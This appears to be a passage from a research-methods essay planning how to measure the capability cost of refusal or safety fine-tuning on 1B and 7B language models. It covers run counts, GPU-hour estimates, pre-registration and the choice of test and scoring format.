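Rotated lettered scoring and cloze scoring together produce about 281,000 option scores per MMLU run. Twelve runs produce 3.4 million scores, which take up only about 14 megabytes.

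### A plan for a 1B model

Suppose a researcher wants to measure the tax that refusal training imposes on a 1B model. The model scores at least 45% on the chosen four-option tests, and the assumed standard deviation between seeds is 1 point. The usual sample-size formula gives about 6 runs per arm to detect a 2-point tax and about 21 to detect a 1-point tax, or 12 and 42 runs in total across the safety and control arms. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs, so it would be sensible to add a seventh run per arm to the smaller design.

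Each run uses 10,000 examples of 500 tokens, repeated three times, or 15 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a modern GPU might sustain 100 trillion operations a second. The estimated costs are:

| | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 15 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 12 runs (2-point tax) | 3 GPU-hours | 21 GPU-hours |
| 42 runs (1-point tax) | 10.5 GPU-hours | 73.5 GPU-hours |

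These figures are for supervised fine-tuning and depend on the hardware, but the ratio should stay close to seven. The 42 runs of the 1B model together cost as much as six runs of the 7B model. A small model's main advantage here is that researchers can afford the repeat runs its noisy scores require.

Other methods take more computation. DPO takes nearly three times as much per example because it processes two answers for each prompt and also runs the frozen copy of the model. Reinforcement learning takes far more because the model has to write answers during training. Each arm of the Greek experiment took about 78 GPU-hours, so twelve arms would take about 940. Human labels cost the same whatever the size of the model.

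Before training, the researcher should write down the main test and its format, the 2-point margin, the target safety level and a rule for failed runs. A run that collapses should normally stay in the results, since a developer could get the same outcome.

After the first 12 runs, six per arm, the researcher can check the assumed standard deviation. If the measured value is 1 point, the true value probably lies between 0.7 and 1.8. If the measured value is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point tax takes about 12 runs per arm, and the researcher should add six to each. The decision to add runs should depend only on the spread between runs, because adding them when the tax looks interesting and stopping when it becomes significant would make false findings more likely.

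If safety tuning has no effect on capability, this plan has nearly a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. If the true tax is 1 point, the chance is a little under half, even though 1 point is inside the margin. A failure to show equivalence would be inconclusive, and only more runs could settle the question.

### Objections to the protocol

Many groups can't afford this many runs, especially for larger models, and cost has already limited safety research. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* varied the seed on only the cheaper of two datasets. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini once through OpenAI cost $17.42 on that dataset and $37.95 on the other. A group with a small budget can still report the smallest tax its experiment could have detected, which is about 2.6 points with three runs per arm and a standard deviation of 1 point. It can also test one method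 thoroughly instead of comparing five methods with one run each.

A more serious objection is that tasks chosen for a clear signal may miss the abilities that safety tuning damages, because the criteria favour tests whose scores improve steadily during pretraining. The largest losses that Sun and colleagues found in their 0.5B model were in following instructions, which ordinary multiple-choice tests don't measure. For a similar reason, Penedo and colleagues made an exception for one French question-answering test with written answers and a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.9. They kept it because tests with fixed options can't show whether a model writes fluently or in the right language.

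The best approach is to keep two lists of tests. Those that meet the criteria provide the main estimate, and the rest appear separately with their wide confidence intervals, so that a large loss on one of them can prompt a closer study. Researchers could also deliberately damage a copy of the model, such as by adding noise to its weights, and check which test scores fall. If a test's score doesn't fall after known damage, a steady score on that test after safety tuning isn't evidence that the tuning is harmless. But no choice of tests can reveal the loss of an ability that the small model barely had.

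Averaging across formats may hide a real effect. If a model loses 4 points with cloze scoring and gains 4 with lettered scoring, the average shows no change. Scores also differ widely between formats. Across the 22 models of Lee and colleagues, MMLU scores averaged 63.6% with lettered scoring and 40.1% with cloze scoring, while PIQA scores averaged 60.3% with lettered scoring and 78.0% with cloze scoring. The protocol therefore averages only over rotations of the same lettered question and reports cloze scores separately. Reporting both formats raises the risk of a false positive, so the researcher has to name the main format before training.
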